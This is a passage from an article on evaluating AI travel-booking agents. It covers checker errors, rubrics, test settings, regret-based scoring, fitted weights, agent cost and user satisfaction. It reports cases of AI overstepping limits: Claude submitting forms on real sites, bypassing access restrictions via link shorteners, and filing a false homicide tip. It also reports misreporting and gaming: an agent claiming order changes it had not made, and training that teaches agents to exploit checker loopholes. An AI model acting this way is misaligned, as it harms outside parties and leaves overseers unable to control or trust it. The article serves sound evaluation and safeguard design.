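This is easy to compute, and it gives partial credit where a state check could only fail the agent. The partial credit can be misleading, though, because it rewards progress through a task, and a traveller needs a completed booking. In the same tests, an older agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, scored 53.0 percent even though 52 percent of its runs ended in an error, such as reaching the limit of 40 steps or repeating the same action too often. Another, AppAgent, scored 25.2 percent with errors in 96 percent of its runs.

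Consider a rubric for the Chicago trip with five criteria:

- The agent opened a page of fares.
- It compared at least three flights.
- It looked up the address of the meeting.
- It told the traveller the departure time before paying.
- It bought a ticket that lands by 09:00.

An agent that does everything except buy the ticket scores 4/5. Another agent that opens the fares page, tells the traveller when B leaves and buys the ticket scores only 3/5, even though the first agent left the traveller without a ticket.

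An evaluator can prevent this by moving the purchase from the rubric to the feasibility gate. The remaining criteria should mostly describe the result rather than the agent's steps, since an agent that already knows the meeting's address doesn't need to look it up. Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how finely the rubric's author divides the work. If the author replaces "compared at least three flights" with a separate criterion for each flight, the comparison counts three times as much, though it matters no more to the traveller.

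Rubrics are therefore a fallback for when the evaluator can't list the flights on sale or can't estimate what the traveller would give up for each advantage. When the evaluator can do both, regret is more informative.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers can reject good bookings. Suppose the traveller has a $50 credit with the airline, and the agent uses it to buy A. The card is charged $130, so a program that checks for a $180 charge fails the agent. A program that accepts only O'Hare, the larger of Chicago's two main airports, rejects a flight to Midway even if Midway is closer to the meeting. Some checkers also fail an agent that followed the user's instruction to stop before paying.

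These errors usually arise when the evaluator writes down one expected record and requires an exact match. It is safer to test conditions, such as whether the flight arrives at either airport and whether the traveller approved the total cost after credits.

Checkers can also pass agents that accomplished nothing. Suppose a traveller wants a nonstop flight for under $150, and none exists. The agent should buy nothing and explain why, which leaves the booking system unchanged. An agent that crashes on the login page also leaves it unchanged, so a checker that looks only at the system's final state passes both. If 20 of 100 tasks are of this kind, an agent that never does anything scores 20 percent. The checker should also require evidence that the agent searched and told the user the result. A useful precaution is to run a do-nothing agent through the whole test and publish its score next to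 the others. Audits have found errors of both kinds in published benchmarks.

A little arithmetic shows how such errors distort a comparison. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *m* the share of good outcomes that the checker fails, and *f* the share of bad outcomes that it passes. Then:

reported pass rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *m* at 5 percent and *f* at 10 percent, an agent that really succeeds 60 percent of the time gets a reported rate of 61 percent. The two rates are close because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, even though the checker gives the wrong verdict on 7 percent of the tasks. An agent that really succeeds 90 percent of the time gets a reported rate of 86.5 percent. The gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, but their order stays the same.

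The ranking of the two agents is reliable only if the checker's error rates are the same for both. An agent that often gives up will benefit more from a checker that accepts inaction, and an agent that finds unusual but good solutions will lose more points under one that requires an exact match. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of passes and failures from each agent, not just from the test as a whole.

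Checker errors matter more when developers also use the test for training. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns UserBench into a training environment called TravelGym, with 925 training cases and 471 test cases. A language model plays the user, while fixed rules score the agent's choices. These rules are consistent, but training rewards the agent for any choice they wrongly accept, so an agent that rarely exploited a loophole at first may learn to do so regularly.

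### Four places to run the test

The evaluator can run the same checks in several settings. One is a replica site, a working copy of a booking website on the evaluator's own servers, with a pretend payment system. Another is a frozen snapshot, a saved set of flights and prices that the agent can search. The evaluator can also send the agent to the live web, or let real customers use the agent for their own trips.

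| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica site | Realistic pages and forms, often with invented flights | High, because the evaluator can reset it | High to build, low per run | Very little |
| Frozen snapshot | Real fares, but they never change | High | Moderate to build, low per run | Very little |
| Live web | Real pages, fares and seats | Low | Little to build, high per run if the agent buys | Unwanted purchases and false submissions to real organisations |
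| Real customers | Highest | Lowest | High, including support and refunds | Lost money and missed meetings |

A replica is good for finding mistakes in the purchase, such as pressing the payment button twice or accepting insurance that the traveller didn't want. A snapshot is better for testing the choice of flight, because the fares are real and the evaluator can calculate regret. UserBench uses invented options because its researchers wanted consistent search results and were not testing how well agents search online.

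COMPASS shows that tests on a closed database can be repeatable. Qin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through the benchmark five times, and its acceptable rate stayed between 66.1 and 68.8 percent, even though the simulated user's behaviour varied. On the live web, a three-point change could come from the agent, the fares or a redesigned page.

An evaluator can combine the two by filling a replica with fares from a snapshot and then scripting the changes that a snapshot lacks. For example, B's price could rise from $320 to $345 at the payment page. A careful agent would ask the traveller again before paying. The comparison stays fair because every agent faces the same increase at the same point.

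Live tests include events that nobody thought to script. Wang and colleagues, who tested their agents on a real phone, point out that mobile apps show pop-up advertisements and often change their layouts. But buying B in 100 test runs would cost $32,000 before any refunds and temporarily take 100 seats off sale. The evaluator can stop each run at the payment page, but then the state check has no booking to inspect.

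Airlines may also refuse to deal with AI agents. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 United said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the airline's contract with passengers now prohibits unauthorised outside agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets, and lets United cancel reservations that break the rule. Cross also reports a commercial motive, which is that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want another intermediary between the airline and its customers.

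The ban's start date is less clear. Cross dates the contract change to 11 November, but EconoTimes' *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (2026) notes that the airline did not give an effective date.

Under the ban, a test booking could pass every check and disappear the next day. Stopping before payment may not be enough to comply, either. Schlappig (2026) warns in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that the ban's broad wording could also affect tools that only search for flights available with frequent-flyer miles.

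The ban also complicates regret. Suppose B is a United flight and the agent books A for the consultant. The regret is $160 compared with every flight on sale, but zero compared with the flights the agent was allowed to buy. The first figure measures what the consultant loses by leaving the purchase to an agent, while the second is a fairer measure of the agent's choice. An evaluator should report both, and check whether the agent mentioned B so that the consultant could buy it directly.

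Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government sites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

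Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, even though it judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

A travel test carries a similar risk, because an agent playing an invented passenger could file a real refund claim or change a stranger's booking. Telling the agent not to submit anything is weak protection. In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. The evaluator should block purchases and form submissions using controls the agent cannot change, and supply a payment card that cannot be charged.

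Only real customers can say whether a booking suited an actual trip, but the evaluator should involve them last, after the agent has passed tests in which mistakes have no real consequences. Even then, the agent need not buy anything at first. A customer books a flight as usual, the agent separately proposes one for the same trip, and the evaluator saves the fares on sale at that moment. The customer then compares the two flights. People may favour the flight they chose themselves, so the evaluator should ask some of them to judge the options before they book.

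## Combining price, timing and effort into one score

To calculate regret, an evaluator has to express everything about a flight in one unit. The fare is already in dollars, so the simplest method is to put a dollar price on the other things the traveller cares about. For the trip to Chicago, the formula could be:

total cost = price + *v* × hours of travel + *e* × hours of departure before 07:00

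The weight *v* is what the traveller would pay to shorten the journey by an hour. The weight *e* is what they would pay to leave an hour later, up to 07:00. The best flight has the lowest total. The table applies two invented sets of weights to the three flights.

| Flight | Price | Hours of travel | Hours before 07:00 | Total if *v* = $30, *e* = $40 | Total if *v* = $60, *e* = $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
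| A | $180 | 2.75 | 1.5 | **$322.50** | $525 |
| B | $320 | 2.75 | 0 | $402.50 | **$485** |
| C | $210 | 4.42 | 1 | $382.50 | $595 |

The first traveller should fly A and the second should fly B. Regret is the gap between the totals, which is $80 if the first traveller books B and $40 if the second books A. A and B take equally long, so *v* doesn't affect the choice between them, and they still tie when *e* is about $93. C is the best flight only for someone who values an hour of travel at less than $10, and then only for a limited range of *e*.

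The 07:00 cut-off is also invented, and it matters as much as the weights. If the evaluator counts only the hours before 06:00, A leaves half an hour too early instead of an hour and a half, and the two flights tie at $280 an hour instead of $93. The second traveller's total for A falls to $405, which makes A the better flight. An evaluator should ask the traveller how early a start has to be before it bothers them, as well as how much it bothers them.

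The formula also leaves out the risk that C's connection will make the traveler miss the meeting. An evaluator can add the probability of missing the meeting multiplied by the cost of missing it. With a 5 percent chance and a cost of $2,000, C's total rises by $100.

### Where adding up fails

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. The formula above prices each feature separately and adds the results, so it is an additive utility function with the sign reversed. This lets the evaluator estimate one weight at a time, but the formula is correct only if the features are independent, meaning that what the traveller would pay to improve one does not depend on the others.

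The terms can be independent even if the penalty per hour varies. Leaving at 05:30 may be much more than three times as bad as leaving at 06:30, and the evaluator can allow for this by replacing *e* × hours with a curve and still adding the terms together.

Connections are harder to score. A 40-minute delay hardly matters if a one-stop flight is due to land at 07:30, but it makes the traveller miss the start of the meeting if the flight is due at 09:25. The penalty for a connection should therefore depend on the arrival time instead of being the same for every one-stop flight.

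A combined score can rank a flight first even if it makes the traveller miss the meeting. Suppose a nonstop flight costs $60, leaves at 08:30 and lands at 10:15, after the first traveller's meeting has begun. Its total for that traveller is $142.50, by far the lowest, but no low fare makes up for missing the meeting. The evaluator could add a penalty of several thousand dollars for late arrival, but a feasibility gate that rejects late arrivals has the same effect without anyone having to guess the size of the penalty.

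### Fitting the weights to satisfaction

An evaluator with real users can estimate the weights instead of inventing them. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed the best-known method for doing this, for telephone systems that gave out information such as train times. Users rate how satisfied they were, since they may not know how much they care about speed or accuracy, and a regression then finds the weights that best predict their ratings.

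The method has five steps:

1. Write the task as a list of attributes with correct values, such as departure city, arrival city and time.
2. Measure success by how often the values in the conversations match the correct ones, after correcting for chance.
3. Measure the costs of each conversation, such as its length or the number of repairs, which are utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings.
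4. Put every measure on the same scale.
5. Ask users how satisfied they were, and fit the weights to their answers by linear regression.

For step 2, Walker and colleagues use a statistic called kappa:

κ = [P(A) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)]

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one example, P(E) is 0.079. One agent gets 79.5 percent of the values right, which gives a kappa of 0.777, and another gets 59 percent right, which gives a kappa of 0.555.

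For step 4, they convert each measure to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

The score for a conversation is then:

performance = α × N(κ) − [*w*₁ × N(cost 1) + *w*₂ × N(cost 2) + …]

The paper illustrates this with made-up data from 16 users. Eight talk to agent A, which stops to confirm what it has heard, and eight talk to agent B, which includes the confirmation in its next question.

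| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gives performance = 0.40N(κ) − 0.78N(repairs). Conversation length drops out because it correlates so closely with the number of repairs. Agent A's better success rate adds about 0.10 to its score, but its repairs subtract about 0.54, so agent B scores higher even though it gets more trips wrong. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Travelers might also question the weights, since a wrong booking can send them to the wrong city.

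Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their success measure, kappa, does not reflect differences in quality between correct solutions. Their example is an agent that suggests an express train when a local one would also count as correct. Flights A and B would both get a kappa of 1. The paper suggests replacing kappa with a success measure designed for the task. For a flight, total cost in dollars would be a reasonable candidate.

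Another problem with z-scores is that they depend on what else is in the sample. The fares of $180, $320 and $210 have a standard deviation of about $74, so the $140 difference between A and B counts as 1.9 standard deviations. If the evaluator adds a $1,200 first-class seat that nobody would buy, the standard deviation rises to about $485 and the same $140 counts as only 0.3, so price matters much less. Dollars do not have this problem, which is a good reason to use them wherever the evaluator can.

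### What happened on real travel systems

Litman and Pan applied the method to TOOT, a telephone service for train times, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*. A large test followed in June 2000, when recruited callers tried nine spoken travel-planning systems funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, under its Communicator programme. *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Walker, Passonneau and Boland, fitted the formula to the 662 resulting dialogues. Eight systems took part in a second round with frequent travellers in 2001, and Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues compared the two rounds in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*.

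| Test | Dialogues | Variance in satisfaction explained | Weight on success | Weight on time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOOT | 80 | 55% | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Communicator, 2000 | 662 | 37% | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Communicator, 2001 | 1,242 | 27% | 0.32 | −0.44 |

In 2000, success had three times the weight of time, but a year later time had more weight than success. The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed how they measured success, and the callers and trips were different too. But Walker and colleagues suggest that the weights also changed because the systems had become better at completing the task. If nearly every caller gets a booking, success can no longer explain why some callers are happier than others, and its weight falls. Similarly, if every agent put the right name on the ticket, a regression would give that no weight. Fitted weights partly reflect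 how much the agents in the sample differed, so an evaluator should not read them as a list of what travellers value.

Some of the weights are also hard to explain. In 2000, callers were more satisfied with systems that spoke for longer at each turn, so a developer who took that weight literally would make the system talk more. The researchers suspected that the long turns were the ones that presented flights, but when they replaced turn length with a direct measure of flight information, that measure did not predict satisfaction. They concluded the reason was unclear.

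Litman and Pan's experiment provides evidence against simply adding up points. One version of TOOT let callers change how the system ran the conversation. When TOOT started out letting callers lead and confirming nothing, this option raised their willingness to use it again from 1.7 to 3.8 out of 5. When TOOT started out asking for each item and confirming it, the option raised willingness only from 3.5 to 3.6. Any fixed number of points for the option would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two designs.

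The measures in the Communicator model cover whether the caller got the assigned itinerary, how long it took and how well the system understood speech, but not whether the fare was good. Leaving out the fare was reasonable in 2000, when getting any booking from a machine over the phone was an achievement, but the model would have little to measure in a modern agent that books valid flights every time.

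Researchers still use the method. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to programmers who asked an AI assistant whether medical software met privacy requirements. The analysis reduced 21 possible predictors of satisfaction to three, which did not include task success. Satisfaction was lower when responses were longer and when the user or assistant supplied information in more turns, and higher when the assistant took more initiative. With 21 predictors and only 32 dialogues, this is weak evidence that success didn't matter, and the number of turns that supplied information is almost the same as the total number of turns. The researchers nevertheless warn developers not to optimise an agent against the formula, since doing so could make wrong answers more convincing. When satisfaction is unrelated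 to success, weights fitted to satisfaction will reward the wrong things.

### Fitting the weights to experts' choices

An evaluator can show experts two plans and ask which is better, instead of asking users for ratings. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) did this for Trip.com, a large travel site, starting with more than 300,000 requests users made in one month. Of these, 39.3 percent gave only destinations and a length of stay, 38.3 percent described the trip in the user's own words, and 22.4 percent ticked preferences on a list. Most earlier benchmarks assume a detailed list of constraints, so they represent the smallest of these groups.

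The benchmark covers the two larger groups. The agent receives a frozen set of flights, hotels and attractions and writes an itinerary, which gets this reward:

reward = format score + common-sense score + *w*₃ × quality + *w*₄ × preference fit

The first two terms test whether a plan is feasible. A plan that fails a format check, for example by naming a hotel that is not in the data, gets −3 in total. A plan that passes the format checks but breaks a common-sense rule, such as visiting a museum when it is closed, gets 0. A plan that passes both gets 2, plus between 0 and 1 each for quality and preference fit. An infeasible plan therefore always scores lower than a feasible one.

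Quality is a weighted average of seven scores. The scores below are for an invented three-day trip to Chicago, and the weights are the published ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 10 hours of activities each day | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Sights near each other on the same day | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| No needless changes of hotel | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good use of the daytime | 0.4 | 1 |
| No repeated sights | 0.2 | 1 |
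| Variety of sights | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Famous landmarks | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.82** |

Suppose the plan's preference fit is 0.8. For minimal requests, *w*₃ is 1 and *w*₄ is 0.1, so the reward is 2 + 0.82 + 0.08 = 2.90. For requests in the user's own words, *w*₄ is 1.4 and the reward is 2 + 0.82 + 1.12 = 3.94. The same fit adds 14 times as much to the reward in the second case. One possible reason is that the people behind the minimal requests never stated any preferences, and the researchers drew preferences for them from a fixed list.

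The low weight has odd consequences. For a minimal request with a tight budget, booking a five-star hotel every night lowers the reward by 0.03, while planning 11 hours of activities on one of the three days lowers it by 0.08. This half of the benchmark also judges budget only by the hotel's star rating, counting up to two stars as cheap. An overpriced two-star hotel therefore passes, and the $140 price difference between flights A and B would not affect the reward.

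To find the weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners. Three of them compared each of 1,468 pairs of plans, and could choose either plan or neither. Both plans in every pair had already passed the gate, so the experts did not have to judge plans with flaws such as visits to closed museums. The researchers then searched a grid of possible weights for the combination that most often matched the majority's ranking of the two plans.

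The result agreed with the experts on 60.29 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at about 53 to 67 percent. The weights are also loosely determined, since agreement changed by less than three points when the researchers rescaled and smoothed them. The table therefore doesn't establish that experts care seven times as much about pacing as about landmarks.

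For requests in the user's own words, the score depends heavily on a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well the plan matches the request. When the researchers removed this rating, the new ranking of agents had almost no correlation with the original. "Cheap but not horrible" is a request of this kind, so the model's rating would mostly determine how the score weighs sleep against money.

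### What the experts' disagreement implies

The experts also disagreed with one another. Two experts gave the same verdict 71.69 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 59 percent of the pairs of plans. When two experts prefer different plans, any formula has to contradict one of them, so 100 percent agreement with the experts is not a sensible target.

Qu and colleagues estimate how close the formula comes to the achievable maximum. They assume that every comparison has a right answer, that an expert gives it with probability *r*, and that an expert who misses it picks one of the other two options at random. Two experts then agree with this probability:

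agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)² / 2

Setting this to 0.7169 gives an *r* of about 0.84. Under the same assumptions, the formula's 60.29 percent corresponds to about 69 percent agreement with the right answers, or 82 percent of what an expert achieves.

This estimate is probably too generous. It treats the 60.29 percent as agreement with one expert, but the researchers measured agreement with the majority of three, which is more reliable. Under the same assumptions, a clear majority would be right about 96 percent of the time, which puts the formula at about 62 percent instead of 69. The estimate also treats all disagreement as error, but if one expert prefers a relaxed day and another prefers to see more, neither is wrong, and there may be no right answer.

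A score that is unreliable for a single trip can still be useful for comparing agents over many trips. Suppose experts prefer agent A's plan to agent B's on 70 percent of trips, and the score matches their preference 60 percent of the time, whichever agent they prefer. A's plan will then score higher on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent of trips. That ranks the agents correctly, but the evaluator would need about 600 trips to be reasonably sure that the 54 percent was not due to chance.

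The formula did better than that in practice. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on minimal requests. GPT-5.4 won 73, 59, 52 and 46 percent of the comparisons by the formula, and 70, 55, 50 and 48 percent by the experts' verdicts. The order of the four versions was the same, although the researchers kept only the verdicts on which all three experts agreed, which were presumably the easier cases. The score therefore has some ranking validity, at least for these models, but nobody should use it to tell a particular traveller which of two plans is better.

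Trip.com deployed the best of the four versions, which had trained on the parts of the score that fixed rules can compute. In a test with more than 500,000 itineraries, users accepted 16.1 percent of its plans, compared with 7.35 percent for the model it replaced. The two models differed in more than this training, so the score cannot be credited with the whole increase.

### The agent's own cost and waiting time

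The cost and time of running an agent are better kept separate from the trip's price and travel time in the formula. The traveller pays the fare, but the company usually pays for the computing. An hour of travel also affects the traveller differently from an hour in which the agent searches while the traveller does something else.

*HotelQuEST* (Hadad, Iskander and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs on 214 hotel searches. The people who wrote the requests also noted what they meant by vague terms, and a model judge used these notes to score the suggested hotels from 1 to 5. The table shows the cost per request, which is the published total divided by 214. A reranker is a model that reorders search results by relevance.

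| System | Accuracy | Cost per request | Median wait | Wait exceeded by the slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of reviews | 3.00 | about $0 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Search with a small reranker | 3.26 | $0.003 | 3 s | 4 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 3.57 | $0.09 | 69 s | 155 s |
| Qwen3-32B agent | 3.82 | $0.02 | 116 s | 162 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 agent | 4.11 | $0.23 | 123 s | 292 s |
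| Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent | 4.22 | $0.45 | 364 s | 938 s |

These models are old and prices have changed, but the pattern is useful. The most accurate agent cost 45 cents per request, which is trivial next to a $140 difference in fare but comes to about $450,000 for a company with a million requests. Adding the 45 cents to the traveller's total would hide a cost that matters to the company.

Waiting time also needs its own column, and the median is not enough because it doesn't show the longest waits. The Sonnet 3.7 agent took more than 15 minutes on one request in ten. A traveller watching the screen will probably notice a wait that long, though one who has gone to bed will not. The last seat on flight B may also sell in the meantime.

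Hadad and colleagues found that much of this effort was wasted because agents often kept searching after they had enough evidence and repeated nearly identical searches. As the researchers raised the limit on the number of searches, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising.

Whether further search is worthwhile also depends on the traveller. Flight D, the $230 nonstop that leaves at 06:45, is easy to miss because it is on another airline. For the traveller with the first set of weights, D's total cost is $322.50, the same as A's, so finding it gains nothing. For the traveller with the second set, D's total is $425, which is $60 less than B's, so finding it is worth an extra minute of searching.

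### One score or a plot

To rank the agents in the table by a single number, an evaluator has to decide how much a point of accuracy is worth. The figures imply these break-even values:

- Between about 3 and 74 cents per point, the Qwen agent is the best choice.
- Between 74 cents and $1.95, Sonnet 4 is.
- Above $1.95, Sonnet 3.7 is.

Below about 3 cents, plain search is enough, with or without the reranker. Anyone who builds a leaderboard with one combined score has already picked a value somewhere in this range, and readers who would have picked a different value get the wrong winner without knowing it.

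A plot of accuracy against cost, with each agent as a point, lets readers apply their own exchange rate between the two. It also shows which agents are worse than another on both measures. The Haiku agent costs four times as much as the Qwen agent and is less accurate, so Qwen is the better choice on these measures at any exchange rate. But Haiku's median wait is 47 seconds shorter, and it did better on a separate test of whether the data it retrieved supported its answers. An evaluator who plots only accuracy and cost would discard an agent that some users might prefer.

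Qu and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off with time. On requests in the user's own words, GPT-5.4 earned a reward of 1.81 in 28 seconds when it answered directly. When it checked and revised its plan several times, it earned 3.13 but took 107 seconds, which the researchers considered impractical for a live conversation. The best Qwen3-14B version earned 2.20 in 14 seconds. Part of these two systems' lead over the direct answer comes from access to the benchmark's scoring rules, which GPT-5.4 received as feedback while planning and Qwen3-14B was trained on.

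More effort can also lead to worse results. On 50 minimal requests, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 2.48 in 38 seconds when it answered directly, and 1.27 in 204 seconds when it worked through Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs.

Hadad and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal dispatcher could do by sending each request to the most suitable system. With a budget of $1 for all 214 requests, it would reach an accuracy of 4.23, slightly above the best agent, which cost $96. The dispatcher is hypothetical because it knows in advance how each system will score on each request. Chance also inflates its accuracy, because it always picks the highest-scoring system, even when that system did well by luck. Even so, the result suggests that most requests do not need an expensive agent.

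### Comparing the agent with something simpler

A cheap baseline makes both the score and the plot easier to interpret. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argued that agent evaluations need to control for cost because simple baselines can outperform complex agents. According to ZenML's *AI Agent Evaluation Framework for Travel and Accommodation Platform* (2026), Booking.com compares an agent with three simpler systems before deploying it: a language model with instructions only, a model that also gets examples, and a fixed sequence of model calls. It evaluates performance, cost and waiting time separately, and can reject an agent immediately for exceeding strict limits on cost or waiting time. If the agent shows no clear gain, the simpler system is preferable because it is cheaper, faster and easier to maintain.

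Booking.com also considers how many people would benefit. In ZenML's example, a 1 percent improvement for a million users is probably more valuable than a 20 percent improvement for 500. If the percentages refer to tasks completed and each user has one task, that is 10,000 extra successes compared with 100. The company seems to have learned some of this from experience. Pathak, an executive, told VentureBeat that it had begun with a "pretty complicated" set of tools and could probably have started with something much simpler.

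Booking.com's main performance measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes. A model judge counts a task as complete when the agent offers valid options that meet the request and follow the product's rules. This measure works for questions about cancellation policies, but offering either flight A or flight B would probably count as completing the task. A program that always books the cheapest flight landing by 09:00 would then score as well as an agent that had worked out how much the traveller values sleep.

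Regret distinguishes them. Suppose half of the travellers are $20-an-hour students, half are $200-an-hour consultants, and the program books A for everyone. The students lose nothing and the consultants lose $160 each, so the average regret is $80. An agent that costs 45 cents per request is worth considering only if it brings that average below $80, and it has plenty of room to do so.

### Average weights and personal weights

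Most of the formulas above use one set of weights for everyone. The students and consultants value an hour at $110 on average. This is above the $93 at which A and B tie, so a formula with average weights picks B for all of them. The consultants lose nothing, but the students lose $110 each, so the average regret is $55. That is better than always booking the cheapest flight, but nobody in the group actually values an hour at $110. With personal weights, the regret would be zero.

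Mixed groups also make weights harder to estimate. Walker and colleagues' model explained less of the variance in 2001 than in 2000, which they found unsurprising because the 2001 round had two different groups of callers and a wider range of trips.

The obstacle to personal weights is a lack of data. Qu and colleagues needed more than a thousand comparisons to estimate 13 weights loosely, and no traveller will sit through that before booking a flight. Using separate weights for different kinds of request, as they did, is a partial solution. Another is to start from the average and move towards the individual's own figure as evidence accumulates:

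estimate = (*n* × personal figure + *k* × average) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of informative choices the traveller has made, and *k* controls how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the average. Suppose *k* is 4 and a student has made four choices that point to $20 an hour. The estimate is (4 × 20 + 4 × 110) / 8 = $65, which is low enough to switch the recommendation from B to A. A new customer with no history gets the average, which may be wrong for them.

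When the evaluator has a record of what each test traveller wants, the score should use the weights in that record, even if the agent has to work with averages. The evaluator should also report regret separately for different kinds of traveller. An agent that always books B has the same average regret as one that costs every traveller $55, but always booking B is perfect for consultants and poor for students.

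## Asking users whether they are satisfied

A regret figure depends on the evaluator's estimate of what an hour of sleep is worth to a particular traveller. Asking the traveller whether they are happy with the flight avoids the need for that estimate. The answer can also reflect things the formula omits, such as how much work the agent left for the traveller. But it depends on whom the evaluator asks, when, about what and on what scale.

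### Four choices before the first question

The requester is the obvious person to ask, because they know what they meant by "not horrible" and have to get up in time for the flight. A bystander who reads the conversation is cheaper and can rate many agents in an afternoon, but has to guess the traveller's tastes. A travel expert also has to guess, but is more likely to notice a risky connection. If someone else is paying, the evaluator may need to ask them too, since the consultant may be delighted with flight B while the client resents the extra $140.

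What users can judge depends on when they are asked. Satisfaction at delivery is their rating when the agent reports back, before they have checked the result. Satisfaction after verification is their rating once they have seen what the agent changed. On Sunday night, the traveller can rate the agent's message that they are on flight B. They need the airline's confirmation to rate the booking, and they can't rate the trip until Tuesday.

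The evaluator can ask users for one overall rating, or for separate ratings of the outcome, the reasons and the presentation. Separate ratings are more useful if users can judge each one separately, but they often can't.

Numbered scales are easy to average, but the same score can be praise from one traveller and a complaint from another. A choice, such as whether the traveller would pay $140 to switch from option A to option B, is easier to interpret. Questions about success need more answers than yes and no. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used five: the task failed, company policy prevented it, it partly succeeded, it succeeded, or the agent exceeded expectations. The policy answer distinguishes an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that breaks down.

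### Satisfied customers whose task had failed

Companies often compare versions of an agent by having language models play the customers and another language model score the transcripts. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared such scores with whether the agents had done what the customer asked. They ran 25 agents, built on models from six providers, through customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, producing about 3,700 conversations. They measured success mainly with a program that checked the company's database afterwards. Three people also rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded.

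The raters were satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, meaning they gave them at least 5. In 23 of those 40, or 57.5 percent, the agent had failed. In one of those failures, which the raters scored 5.5, a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to the same colour, size and style. The agent said it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged.

| Rating | Conversations | Failed | Failure rate |
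|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

The 57.5 percent sounds alarming, but the comparison with the bottom row matters more. If agents had failed 90 percent of all the tasks, a failure rate of 57.5 percent would make satisfaction a fairly good sign. If they had failed 20 percent, it would make satisfaction a warning. A simple ratio captures this:

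relative risk = failure rate among satisfied conversations / failure rate among all conversations

Here the ratio is 57.5 / 57.3, or 1.00, so knowing that raters were satisfied did not help predict whether the task had failed. The 57.5 percent also depends on which conversations the researchers picked. Agents failed in only 40.2 percent of all 3,700 conversations, and a sample with that failure rate would have produced a lower figure even if satisfaction were just as uninformative.

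The 57.5 percent failure rate comes from only forty conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71 percent. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is better evidence. It was −0.15, with a 95 percent range of roughly −0.31 to 0.01, so a positive link is unlikely.

Bodhwani and colleagues report that 62.1 percent (325 of 523) of the airline conversations rated satisfactory had failed, compared with 24.1 percent for the shop. A language model judged satisfaction from only what the customer would see, so these ratings are not evidence about people. The airline result is still useful because a fixed program alone decided whether those tasks succeeded. But airline tasks may be harder, in which case dissatisfied conversations would also have failed more often.

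A model judge did better when it could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to search, book or change an order. Only 20.0 percent of the conversations it accepted had failed, half the overall rate of 40.2 percent. The figure was 32.7 percent for the judge that saw only the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra evidence, but they also gave the two judges different instructions. One rated how the conversation felt, while the other rated whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task, so either the evidence or the instructions could explain the result. The better-informed judge did less well on the 150 conversations that people rated, where 30 of the 63 it accepted had failed, a relative risk of 0.83.

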